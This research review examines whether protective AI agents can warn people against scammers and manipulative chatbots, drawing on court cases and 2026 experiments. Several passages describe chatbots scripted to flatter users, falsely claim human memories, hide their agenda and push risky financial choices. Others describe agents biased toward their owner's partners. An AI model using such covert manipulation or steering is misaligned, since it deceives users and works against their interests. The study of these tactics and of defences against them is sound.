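The agent could ask questions and let the user decide. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023), which found that people were better at judging whether statements were logical when an AI asked them questions than when it gave them explanations. Asking questions could also reduce dependence on the agent, because users would have to keep thinking.

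Questions can still steer people, though. "How do you know this is your bank?" is fair, but "Why does your sister want you to feel guilty?" assumes that she does. Questions also take time, which someone on the phone with a scammer may not have.

A related idea is to get the user's opinion before revealing the agent's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgments from people and AI instead of showing people the AI's judgment. Its data include DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, in which ChatGPT classified only 52% of headlines correctly, counting "unsure" as wrong. An agent could ask "How likely is it that this is a scam?" before giving its own estimate, and hold a payment if the average of the two estimates was high. But a victim who completely believed the scammer would pull the average down.

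#### Duties of loyalty

Pentland proposes that "loyal agents" have a legal duty to serve the user. Such a duty would directly address the interests of the company that owns the agent, and could forbid it to accept money for influencing what the agent flags. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would separate shopping assistants' recommendations from commercial goals.

A duty of loyalty would be difficult to enforce, because users who don't notice bias won't complain. He and colleagues compare the user to an employer who hires someone without being able to judge their competence or biases beforehand. The duty gives that employer grounds to sue, but they still need evidence. It also wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, since even a perfectly loyal agent can be wrong about a friend.

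#### Audits of whom the agent flags

An auditor could test whether an agent favors its owner's partners by sending it pairs of messages that differ only in the sender and comparing how often it flags each. If the agent flagged 10% of honest offers from competitors but only 5% from its owner's partners, about 430 test messages of each kind would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 6% and 5% with the same chance would take about 8,000 of each. Software can generate that many, and even a small bias could matter to a business when an agent has millions of users.

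The auditor would also have to include manipulative messages, to see whose manipulation the agent misses. Results from laboratory tests may not match performance in real use. AI Watchdog's classifier matched the researchers' scripts 92% of the time on the examples they used to select it, but only about 80% during the experiment. A personalised agent is harder still to audit, because it may treat each user differently, and checking real conversations would mean reading private messages.

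### What would show that an agent protects more than it steers

It is not enough to show that people with an agent follow fewer manipulative recommendations. They might have become suspicious of everything, or they might be avoiding only the manipulation that the agent's owner dislikes. A trial would need to randomly give some people the agent and others none, and then compare how they responded to honest and manipulative offers from different sellers. These invented figures show the share of offers that people might accept:

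| | Manipulative offers from the owner's partners | Manipulative offers from others | Honest offers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent that protects | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| Agent that makes people suspicious | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Agent that steers | 60% | 20% | 58% |

If both kinds of seller made the same number of manipulative offers, all three agents would reduce acceptance of those offers from 60% to 40% on average, even though only the first works as intended. To tell the agents apart, researchers need to include honest offers and record who profits from each sale.

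The trial should also include some deliberate false alarms, with participants' consent, to see whether people check the agent's claims or just obey. It should last for months, so that people have time to become dependent, and researchers should then take the agent away. If its former users are at least as good at spotting manipulation as people who never had it, the agent has not weakened their own judgment.

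## How far evidence from browsers applies to manipulation by people and chatbots

A phishing page cannot do anything about the warning that covers it. A scammer on the phone can hear the victim hesitate and explain the warning away. Conversations differ from web pages in other ways too, though some kinds of manipulation are more like a dangerous website than others:

| | Dangerous website | Fake bank call | Online romance scam | Flattering chatbot |
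| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a fact to check? | Yes, such as the site's real address | Yes, by phoning the bank | Sometimes, such as whose photos they are | For factual claims, but not for flattery |
| When does the harm happen? | When the user enters a password | When the user sends the money | Over weeks or years | Gradually, over many replies |
| Does the user want to stay in contact? | Rarely | Until the money seems safe | Yes | Often |
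| Can the other side answer the warning? | No | Yes, at once | Yes, for as long as they stay in touch | Yes, if the user mentions it |

The browser evidence should apply best to quick scams that involve something that can be checked, which are also the most common. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's 2025 report, 71% of British payment scams in 2024 involved buying something, with an average loss of about £660. Investment and romance scams, which usually take longer, made up 6% of cases but 39% of losses. Browser research may therefore be a fair guide to most scams, though it may not apply well to the slower ones that cost victims the most.

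### When the scammer answers the warning

The consumer group Which? commissioned interviews with 20 people who had lost at least £500 to payment scams, and published them in *The Psychology of Scams*. One of them, Ruth, lost £9,000 to a man who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. He described each screen of the banking app before it appeared, including the fraud warning, and told her what to press.

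Aliyah, a student, lost £1,000 to a similar caller. He told her that a warning would appear with her first payment and that he would remove it for the next one. It did disappear, because her bank did not repeat the warning for payments to the same person, but to Aliyah it looked as if he controlled her account. The warning had made the scam more believable, which could hardly happen with a warning about a web page.

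Ruth and Aliyah had both tried to check their callers' stories. Ruth asked how she could know he wasn't a fraudster. He called it a good question and read out her recent purchases. Aliyah's caller told her to look up the number he was calling from, and it matched her local branch's number because he had faked it. Kevin, who had met a woman on a dating site, asked her whether she was genuine. She said he was making her cry, and he felt guilty.

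These were sensible questions, but the scammer either answered them or chose how the victim would check. A protective agent that only tells people to "ask questions" could therefore make things worse. It should suggest a check that the scammer cannot control, such as calling the number on a bank card. Even then, the scammer can respond. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone posing as a prosecutor might answer an alert with forged court documents.

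### Victims who mislead their bank

Warnings are normally designed for readers who want to avoid the danger and will cooperate, but some romance fraud victims have come to see the bank as an obstacle. The FCA's *Combating romance fraud* (2025) reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six British banks and payment firms, and found that victims gave misleading explanations in 42% of them. One victim supplied forged documents.

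Two decisions by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, describe how this happens. In *DRN-5554339*, a scammer told a man what to say so that his bank wouldn't stop him buying cryptocurrency, and the man agreed. When he had problems with his payments anyway, he switched to another bank and another exchange. In *DRN-5910472*, a bank warned a customer that fraudsters tell their victims to lie. She then said she was withdrawing £6,000 for a boiler and house repairs.

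In the Financial Ombudsman Service case *DRN-6059538*, a Lloyds customer sent about £905,000 abroad in ten payments between September 2023 and February 2024. He had fallen for a woman he met online, who persuaded him to use a fake trading platform. Lloyds questioned him before every payment. He said the first was for solar panels for his home and the rest were for heat pumps and other equipment he needed for a £10 million contract.

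Lloyds explained that scammers give their victims cover stories, and asked the customer several times whether anyone had told him to lie. He replied, "I would never lie to you. You're my bank." He also volunteered that he had no girlfriends and wasn't on any dating sites. His story drew on his own career and he told it well, but it is unclear how much of what he said the scammer had suggested.

The customer's representative argued that coached victims nearly always deny being coached, so Lloyds should have asked for invoices and explained how grooming works. The ombudsman doubted that any reasonable warning would have persuaded the customer, and thought he might have produced false invoices too. But the ombudsman was judging whether Lloyds was to blame, and nobody had tried what the representative suggested, so it might have worked.

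Such cases show how warnings fail, but they can't show how often, because the FCA looked only at frauds that had succeeded. It notes that firms prevent many others. Not every victim in its sample lied. One told staff openly about wanting to send cryptocurrency to a "partner" in the military in Iraq, and staff approved it without challenge.

### Victims who keep paying after being told

Other victims have carried on after being told plainly that they were being scammed. Sun (2025), in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, told Singapore's parliament about a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 over two years to a man she believed worked on an oil rig and would marry her. Her family and the police tried to convince her it was a scam, but she kept paying until the police had spoken to her several times. A 33-year-old man also didn't believe the police or his banks, and tried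 to borrow money from his parents for a fake investment.

The law Sun was proposing lets police restrict the bank accounts of people like these for 30 days at a time, up to about six months, while trying to change their minds. Mothership (2026) reports that one such order stopped a 75-year-old woman who had sent about S$600,000 to a man posing as Elon Musk. *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026) reports that police had issued 12 orders by February 2026. Of these, nine were still in force, two had reached the time limit, and one had been lifted because the person was no longer at risk. Police use these orders only as a last resort, so the recipients are probably among the hardest people to convince.

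Someone can also accept only part of a warning. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5747434*, a man was trying to recover money from a fake investment while still in touch with the woman who had scammed him. He seems to have thought she was another victim. If a warning says only that the investment is fake, the manipulator can agree with it.

More encouraging evidence comes from the FBI, which phones people who appear to be in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) says the bureau notified 3,780 victims in 2025, 78% of whom had not known they were being scammed. It estimates that the warnings saved them about $226 million, or roughly $60,000 each. If that estimate is even partly right, many people do heed such warnings.

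But the FBI doesn't report how many victims kept paying after its call, and its estimate depends on guessing what they would have lost without it. An agent on the project said the first conversations can be delicate, TribLive reported. Some victims stay in contact with scammers even after reporting them, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up*.

### Why people reject a true warning

Urgency is the simplest explanation. Scammers use panic or excitement to keep people from thinking slowly, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's report. Many of the people Which? interviewed were already tired or stressed. Susan was caring for her father, who had just left hospital, when she got a message from someone posing as her daughter and asking for £2,240. She remembers thinking she didn't have time for this. She recalls the cashier at the bank asking whether the request was genuine, but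 she was sure it was.

A pause might have helped Susan. It would do less for someone in a two-year romance, who has had plenty of time to think. Trust matters more in such a case. Kevin tested the woman he had met by asking about obscure 1980s bands, and she always had an answer. According to the regulator's report, loneliness can also make people more willing to believe in a relationship, much as a shortage of money makes them more willing to believe in a bargain. A warning then has to convince someone who badly wants the relationship or the bargain to be real.

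Commitment makes this harder with every payment. After a small first payment, people may feel uneasy and look for signs that they were right to make it. The scammer supplies these signs, such as fake profits, and asks for more. The Lloyds customer first sent £6,000, and every later payment was at least £70,000. Which? gives a similar explanation for why people reject warnings. They find it uncomfortable to hold both the belief and the doubt, so they quickly get rid of the doubt.

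The regulator's report also suggests that people who have reached the payment screen may want to get an unpleasant moment over with. This is a reason to warn them earlier, on the marketplace or in the messaging app where the scam starts.

Shame can stop people from confiding in those who could help. Francesca, who lost £5,000 in a romance scam, hadn't told her family about the relationship because she didn't want them to think she was desperate. Shame may also make a warning harder to accept, since heeding it means admitting that one was fooled. A warning such as "These photos appear online under another name" might therefore work better than "You are being scammed".

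These explanations are plausible but largely untested in this setting. Which? relied on what 20 victims remembered. The regulator's report reviews research from other fields, and according to the report, other researchers have failed to replicate some of it. Neither source shows how much each cause contributes to people's resistance to warnings.

### What an agent can do that a browser page cannot

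A protective agent can answer questions, come back to the subject later and fit what it says to the person, whereas a browser's warning page shows everyone the same few sentences. These are advantages over the browser, even though the comparison so far has made the agent look weaker.

Bank staff who did these things sometimes succeeded where a warning probably had little chance. In one of the FCA's cases, an employee sent a customer stories about romance scams and asked them to look for similarities. When the employee called back, the customer confirmed their own suspicions. Other staff helped customers search for the scammer's photos online. One firm called a victim 11 times in six weeks. A firm that relied heavily on standard chat scripts got poor results in nearly all its cases. The firms differed in other ways, but this is some evidence that a real conversation works better than a fixed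 message.

The Lloyds customer's story about heat pumps would not have fooled an agent that had read his WhatsApp messages. It could have warned him when a professional contact turned romantic and then recommended a trading platform, months before he mortgaged his home. It would have known that he had never sent money abroad. When the woman demanded tax before he could make a withdrawal, it could have recalled what she had promised about withdrawals.

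The agent could also predict what the scammer will do, an approach that worked on Aliyah. If it warns, "If this is a scam, he will tell you that this alert is routine," the scammer's best reply becomes evidence against him. Kim and colleagues have trained a model to predict a scammer's next line. Lloyds's warning about cover stories was also a prediction, and it failed, but it was general and came from a bank that did not know about the woman.

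Relatives can help in ways that software can't. Katie, another of the people Which? interviewed, had sent £4,000 to a man she met online. When her brother became suspicious and messaged him, the man blocked her, and she realised it was a scam. Singapore's police may let a trusted sibling monitor a victim's payments through a joint account, if both agree, instead of restricting the victim's accounts. But someone as ashamed as Francesca might refuse such help, and an agent that contacted her son without permission would probably lose her trust.

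Explanation has limits because the user can tell the scammer everything the agent says and come back with a reply. The agent should win that argument when it can check a fact, such as whether a photo was stolen or a company exists. It has no such advantage when the question is whether someone's affection is real, and people have dismissed warnings about that from their own families and the police.

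A user who is warned about a manipulative chatbot can ask the chatbot itself about the warning. A chatbot used to sell something may give a persuasive answer. In the experiment with sponsored books, a warning and labels reduced the chatbot's influence only slightly. A chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded agreement might agree with the warning and then keep flattering them. The victims above were all dealing with human scammers, so their cases don't show that people attached to a chatbot would resist warnings in the same way.

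### Which browser findings to rely on

Warnings that interrupt the user should also work better than passive ones against manipulation, because a passive warning is at least as easy to overlook in a conversation as in a browser. A browser can wait until the user opens a dangerous page, but an agent has to warn earlier, because by the time of payment the user may have already made up their mind.

Clear exits should carry over too, with some changes. A button to hang up and phone the bank suits the fake bank call. In a romance scam, a user who pressed a button to block the other person would be giving up the relationship on the agent's word. The agent could instead suggest a smaller step, such as searching online for the photos or waiting a day before paying, which may turn up something the scammer can't explain.

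False alarms from a personal AI will probably do more harm than false alarms in browsers. Users learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong, and a manipulator can speed this up by reminding them of each mistake. For example, a manipulator could answer a correct warning by pointing out that the AI had wrongly given the same warning about the user's sister.

The finding that people can be safe without understanding why may not apply to manipulation by people and chatbots. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning made many more people turn back, although they understood the danger hardly any better. That can be enough on the web, because the browser shows its warning again if they return. But someone who hangs up on a fake bank call without understanding why may answer when the phone rings again. The caller can say that hackers cut off the first call, and may be more convincing than before.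 So even if many people heed a warning when it appears, it could give them little protection a week later.

### Data that would settle the question

A trial would mainly need to measure what happens after the warning. A phone company could randomly assign users to get no warning, a fixed alert with a button to hang up, or an agent that also explains its warning and answers questions. Researchers would record whether the call ended, whether contact resumed, and whether the user sent money through any bank within the next month. If the browser findings apply, most people who hang up will stay safe with either kind of warning. If the scammer's reply matters as much as victims' accounts suggest, the fixed alert will lose much of its early advantage over no warning, and the agent will lose less.

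The trial should report results separately for each type of scam, and for people warned before their first payment and those warned after it. It should also include honest calls, to show how many the warnings cut short. The phone company knows when a call ends but not whether the user sent money, so it would need bank records, with users' permission.

The FBI could get some evidence sooner. If its agents can't phone everyone at once, they could call people in random order and compare how many of those already called pay again with how many of those still waiting do. If 30% of people would pay again without a call and 20% would after one, about 290 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The FBI notified 13 times as many in 2025.

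## Experiments that warned people during a manipulative conversation

The evidence so far comes mostly from warnings about websites and payments, and from victims' own accounts. In 2026, several experiments tested the question more directly by warning people while a chatbot or a caller was trying to manipulate them. The warnings usually helped. In three experiments, they cut a chatbot's influence by about a quarter, by half and by nearly four-fifths. The two larger effects came from warnings that revealed exactly what the chatbot was trying to do, which a real protective agent would have to work out from the conversation.

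### A dog that barks at the chatbot

To test AI Watchdog, Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris with a chatbot, and then to research a work presentation on the pros and cons of social media. GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's replies. At ten fixed points, five in each task, it had instructions to manipulate the user:

- It flattered the user before making a suggestion.
- It described one option much more warmly than another.
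- It claimed human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- It slipped in a topic that the user had not raised.
- It encouraged something unwise, such as putting clients' names in the presentation.

After each manipulation the user had to make a choice, and the researchers counted how often people chose what the chatbot favoured.

The protective agent was a cartoon dog beside the chat. It slept when nothing was happening, watched while the conversation went on, and barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. When it barked, the screen also showed the name of the suspected tactic and a question to make the user reconsider what the chatbot had just written, but the dog never told users what to choose.

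There were five groups of 30 people. One had no help. Two got the dog's just-in-time warnings, which appear at the moment of the suspected manipulation. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply to it before continuing. The last two groups got prebunking, or teaching about manipulative tactics before people meet them. Both read a briefing on the five tactics, and one also had to make up a manipulative message. Everyone could click a flag beside any message that seemed manipulative.

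| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference. People who got them followed about 5.4 of the ten recommendations, compared with 7.2 for people with no help. Because the groups were small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.8 recommendations.

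One of the ten choices was between two real hotels in Paris. The chatbot praised the one with the lower Google rating and the higher nightly price. Half of the people with no help (about 15) chose it, compared with 13% (about 4) of those who got warnings they could dismiss.

This is the experiment's most convincing result, because one hotel was plainly worse and anyone who opened the listings could see it. Most of the other choices were whether to accept a suggestion, and declining was not obviously wiser. A museum can be worth visiting even if the chatbot complimented the user before suggesting it, so some of the fall in compliance may be people turning down suggestions they would have enjoyed. Participants also made choices after honest replies, which could have shown whether the dog made them reject good advice too, but the results cover only choices made after manipulative replies.

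The last manipulation in each task came in the chatbot's final reply. People left 18% of these last choices unanswered, and the researchers counted those as resistance. If the dog made people quit sooner, this would have exaggerated its effect. Quitting cannot explain the result for the hotel choice, which came much earlier in the conversation.

### Requiring a reply, or teaching people in advance

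Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected that requiring written replies would work best. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because people have to think before they can continue. It had worked in earlier experiments where people made a single decision with advice from an AI, but here it did not help people significantly more than having no help.

One reason may be how often the dog barked. Judging by the detector's error counts, it barked at about 13 of the chatbot's 28 replies, including about four that the script meant to be honest. Answering that many warnings in writing takes more effort than dismissing them. The answers also had no minimum length, so someone could type "ok" and continue without thinking. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention that people needed to judge the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention.

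What people have to write probably matters as well. Typing out the name "Miicr0s0ft" helped people in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, probably because it drew their attention to the misspelling. Answering a general question about the conversation may instead hurt, by prompting people to defend what they already wanted to do. In the choices where the chatbot favoured one option, the group that had to write replies chose that option more often than any other group, even though the dog had usually barked. This hints at such an effect, but with only 30 people in the group, it could easily be chance.

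The experiment suggests that designers shouldn't add work for users on the assumption that more thinking means more protection. It does not show that requiring a reply is harmful, or even worse than a warning people can dismiss. The two groups with the dog differed by about nine points, which was not significant either.

The prebunking results are also easy to misread. Each briefing reduced compliance by about 12 points, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the dismissible warnings reduced it by only about six points more. A larger experiment might find that a briefing works nearly as well as the dog. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports the view that advance warnings can work. Its participants saw either a general warning or none before chatting with an AI model that tried to change their views. One of its studies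 also told some participants about the model's specific motives.

If a briefing did work nearly as well, the case for a protective agent would be weaker, because a briefing doesn't need to read anyone's messages and never interrupts an honest conversation. But participants encountered the manipulation minutes after reading about it. Someone who took a course on scams in January may not remember it during a frightening phone call in June, when an agent could still warn them.

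### Revealing what the chatbot wants

DISARM could name a tactic, as the dog could, but it also told users what the chatbot was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues tested it with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful aim, for example to push the user towards high-risk financial decisions. It could use the 17 manipulative tactics, but was instructed never to reveal that it had an agenda.

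Each person sent between seven and ten messages. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice in the middle of the screen saying that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice also marked the earlier replies that had already used a manipulative tactic. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with how it might influence them and the hidden aim behind it. A summary, designed like a nutrition label, counted the tactics used so far.

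Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after talking with a chatbot that tried to raise their rating. Without the disclosures, the average rating rose 15.3 points, from 37 to 53, so people went from doubting the statement to slightly believing it. With the disclosures, it rose only 3.3 points, 78% less.

The chatbot may not have caused even that small rise. The experiment offered people topics they had first rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again. This would affect both groups equally, so it does not cast doubt on the 12-point difference between them.

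People who saw the disclosures also thought much worse of the chatbot. Their ratings of its ethics were lower by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary), and their ratings of its intentions were lower by 0.84. Their plans to act on its advice differed less, by 0.52. So some people concluded that the chatbot was unethical but still intended to follow at least part of its advice. That can be reasonable, since a manipulative adviser can mix good advice with bad, but a careful manipulator would use the good advice to hide the harmful part.

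At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do and asked about its advice again. People who had seen no disclosures during the conversation now thought less of the advice, but they still rated it more highly, and were more willing to act on it, than people who had seen disclosures. If this result holds up, a warning during the conversation weakens the effect of manipulative advice more than the same information given a few minutes later. An agent that reviewed its user's chats each evening would be less intrusive, but its warnings might come too late to change much.

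#### Nearly perfect warnings

DISARM's warnings were much better than any that a real agent could give today. The chatbot planned each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and DISARM displayed the plan's contents, so it did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues also tried to build a detector that used only the conversation, but it rarely agreed with human judges more than chance would predict. The 78% reduction is therefore an estimate of what near-perfect detection could achieve.

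The manipulative chatbot was also unusually easy to discourage, because it had instructions to back off when the user resisted. A warning that prompted one sceptical reply could therefore also reduce the pressure in the next message. A scammer who meets resistance is more likely to try something else, as the fake bank employee did when Ruth asked how she could know he wasn't a fraudster. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, since they had to say whether the chatbot had changed their minds just after using an interface that called it manipulative.

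The most serious gap is that no group talked to an honest chatbot, so the results don't show whether people discounted just the manipulative parts of the conversation or simply stopped believing chatbots. Trust in AI assistants in general fell during the study, but it fell in both groups, and only after everyone had learned that the chatbot was manipulating them. On one question out of four, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, trust fell further among people who had seen the disclosures. The disclosures may therefore have made people somewhat more suspicious of AI in general, but most of the fall had another cause.

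#### Revealing the aim of an honest argument

A larger experiment also found that revealing the chatbot's aim helps. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group got no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label, modelled on a European Union design, saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

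| Disclosure | Rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label alone made no difference, although nearly everyone remembered seeing it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway, so the label added no new information. Many protective agents could make the same mistake of warning users about something they already know, such as telling someone in a shop that they are talking to a salesperson.

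Seeing the instructions halved the chatbot's influence. The reduction appeared for all 60 policies that participants discussed, once the researchers adjusted for the small number of people per policy. People who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages than people who saw nothing, so they weren't just ending the conversation sooner. They also reported arguing back more in their minds.

But the chatbot mainly used facts and evidence to persuade people. It was manipulative because it hid its goal, and hiding a goal doesn't make the arguments bad. If some of the policies were good ideas and the facts were right, the disclosure made people less likely to accept a sound argument. A protective agent that exposed a hidden motive could have the same effect. For example, a doctor may have an agenda of getting a patient to stop smoking, but the patient would still be wrong to discount what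 the doctor says about how smoking affects the lungs.

### Predicting a scammer's next line

All but one of these experiments involved chatbots. The exception, by Kim and colleagues, tested SCRIPTMIND, the system that predicts what a phone scammer will say next. Korean adults listened through headphones to a man posing as a public prosecutor. He claimed that the police had found bank accounts in the listener's name while arresting a fraud gang, and later he asked about the listener's real accounts and how much was in them.

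The researchers recruited 98 people and analysed the results of 90, in three groups of 30. One group got no warnings. Another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information. The third saw predictions of the caller's next line throughout the call, together with the words "Warning!! This is a scam call", the logo of the Korean police and an alert tone. After each of the call's five stages, people rated whether the caller was a real investigator (1) or a scammer (7), with 4 meaning that they weren't sure:

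| Stage of the call | No warning | Single warning | Repeated predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The caller describes a made-up case | 5.07 | 5.40 | 5.63 |
| He links the listener to it | 4.80 | 4.77 | 5.60 |
| He sets up a recorded interview | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| He asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| He announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The groups differed significantly only in the last two stages. By the end, people with no warning had gone back to being unsure, while those with either kind of warning remained fairly suspicious. Suspicion ended at 5.73 with repeated predictions and 5.63 with a single warning, so the repeated predictions seem to have added little once both groups had been told that the call was a scam.

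Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that a single warning can be enough, although they conclude that it isn't. They found no significant difference in average suspicion over the whole call between people who got a single warning and people who got none. But the warning didn't appear until the fourth stage, so the average includes three stages in which both groups heard the same thing. In the final stage, people who had seen the warning were 1.2 points more suspicious. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 40 experiments, although that figure doesn't account for there being five stages to choose from. A single well-timed warning may provide most of the benefit of repeated warnings, which would suit people who don't want their phone to interrupt them every few minutes.

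In the third stage, the caller turned to dull procedural matters, such as asking the listener to find a quiet room for the recording, and suspicion fell in every group. Even people who had been seeing a police logo and the words "This is a scam call" averaged only 4.63, not far above "not sure". The caller's calm, bureaucratic manner apparently partly cancelled out even this blunt warning.

The experiment probably understates how much a warning could add in real life, because the researchers had to tell everyone from the start, for ethical reasons, that the call might be a scam. Other conditions favored the warnings more than real life would. The researchers picked out accurate predictions to display, so nobody saw the system get one wrong. Participants only listened, so the caller could not respond to their hesitation. Their average anxiety stayed a little below the midpoint of the scale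 throughout, whereas a real victim may be terrified of arrest. The experiment measured suspicion and feelings, but not whether anyone would have hung up.

It is also unclear how predictions would affect users during an honest call. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) describes a system that predicts replies in text conversations. Its predictions sound like a scammer's even when the other person is honest, which the researchers had to explain to the people testing it. Suppose a real police officer phones about a stolen car, and the screen shows a prediction that he will ask for bank details. A patient user might wait, see that he never asks, and conclude that the call is genuine, while a nervous user might hang up.

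### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

The experiment with the dog suggests that people can resist manipulation without noticing it. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The dismissible warnings changed what people chose without making them flag more messages. Afterwards, people who had received about a dozen of these warnings thought manipulation had been no more common than did people who had never seen the dog.

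The flags may be a poor measure of what people noticed. Flagging a message took effort and earned nothing, and it probably seemed especially pointless when the dog had just barked at the same message. This could explain why people who got a briefing, and had no dog to warn them, flagged about 10% of the manipulative messages. It doesn't explain the ratings afterwards. Perhaps people did not really accept that the chatbot was manipulating them, but the barking still made them check a few things, such as the hotel's price.

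People can also notice manipulation and still give in to it. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, asked 528 British people to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels after talking to a shopping assistant. The assistant secretly promoted one of them, chosen at random. Participants knew it worked for a seller who would rather sell some books than others. When asked later, 61% said it had tried to influence them, and nearly all of them correctly named the book it was promoting. They were still significantly more likely to choose that book. Overall, about 36% of people would have picked the other novel if the assistant had promoted it instead.

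This is weaker evidence than it appears, because people were asked about the assistant's influence after they had chosen, with a possible £2 bonus for answering correctly. Some may have worked out what the assistant was doing only when they had a reason to think about it. A warning before the choice would have helped those people more than this result implies.

Giving in can also be reasonable. The two novels had similar prices and ratings, so people lost little by taking the one the assistant recommended. In the experiment with the dog, the chatbot's claim to human memories was the tactic people flagged most often (14%), yet they followed 73% of the recommendations that came with it. A bakery may still be excellent even if the chatbot recommending it falsely claims to remember the smell of bread.

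Flattery is more worrying because people flagged it only 4% of the time but followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. They may have followed these suggestions because flattery made ordinary ones seem better than they were.

Participants who scored higher on a test of telling real news from fake flagged slightly more manipulative messages, but they followed the chatbot's recommendations about as often as everyone else.

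In the other two chatbot experiments, people who were warned were both more aware of the manipulation and less swayed by it. People who saw DISARM's disclosures rated the advice as more biased and changed their beliefs less. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions were more aware of the attempt to persuade them and were less persuaded. Both experiments asked people directly what they thought of the conversation instead of relying on them to click a flag. Both also revealed the chatbot's aim, whereas the dog only named a tactic. Users who know that the chatbot is meant to sell them risky investments have a better idea of what to watch out for than users who know only that a message contains flattery.

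Salvi and colleagues give a similar explanation for why "Sponsored" labels did so little in their book experiment. The labels marked certain books as advertisements but did not help people see that the chatbot's arguments for those books were part of the advertising.

Even with the aim in plain view, people rarely confronted the chatbot about it. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from people who saw DISARM's disclosures by how they responded to the chatbot:

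| Type of message | Share of messages | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No resistance | 40.5% | Thanking the chatbot and moving on |
| Disputing what it said | 28.4% | Asking for sources |
| Changing how it answered | 24.0% | Asking for other options |
| Showing emotion or disbelief | 7.0% | Saying that they felt uneasy |
| Confronting its motives | 4.6% | Asking whether it was manipulating them |

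The first figure includes many messages sent before the warning appeared, so it doesn't show how often people ignored the warning. The warning came after the third reply, and nobody could send more than ten messages, so the 238 people in this group could have sent at most 1,666 messages after seeing it. At least 261 of the 1,927 messages must therefore have been sent earlier. If the count includes everyone's first three messages, those make up 37% of the total, and people may have resisted quite often after the warning.

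People who offered no resistance in more of their messages tended to move further towards the chatbot's view. Confronting the chatbot's motives was not reliably linked to which way people moved. People who were harder to persuade in the first place probably argued more, so arguing may not be what protected them. These results are therefore not enough to show that an agent should teach its user to argue about the facts and ignore motives. An experiment could test this by suggesting a different kind of reply to each group, such as "What are the other options?" or "What do you gain if I agree?"

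### What the participants could not do

The best response to a manipulator is often to leave, and none of these experiments properly tested whether a warning makes people do so. DISARM's users had to send at least seven messages, four of them after a notice said the chatbot could be manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation, and listeners in the SCRIPTMIND experiment heard the whole call. These requirements could make the warnings look less effective than they are, because people who would have left had to stay. The experiments also left out the hardest part of a real scam, which is ending the call while the scammer begs or threatens the victim.

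Participants had no money at risk, either, because they weren't really booking the overpriced hotel. In the older experiment with bank customers, people using their own accounts were more careful than people playing a role, so real stakes might make warnings more effective. But real stakes also give people reasons to reject a warning. Someone who has already sent £6,000 to an online girlfriend has far more to lose by believing the agent than a participant who has spent ten minutes planning an imaginary holiday.

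In these experiments, no one used a protective agent for longer than a single session. Over several weeks, people might come to trust the agent, grow tired of it or learn to do without it, and manipulation may work differently too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some had a chatbot that quietly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

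If everyday covert persuasion is this weak, a protective agent has little to prevent, and its interruptions could easily do more harm than good. Experiments in which a chatbot manipulates someone every few messages would then make warnings look more useful than they are in everyday chats. This argument is strongest for political opinions, which most people's chats touch on only occasionally. It doesn't apply to scammers, because they pursue the same goal in every message and need to succeed only once.

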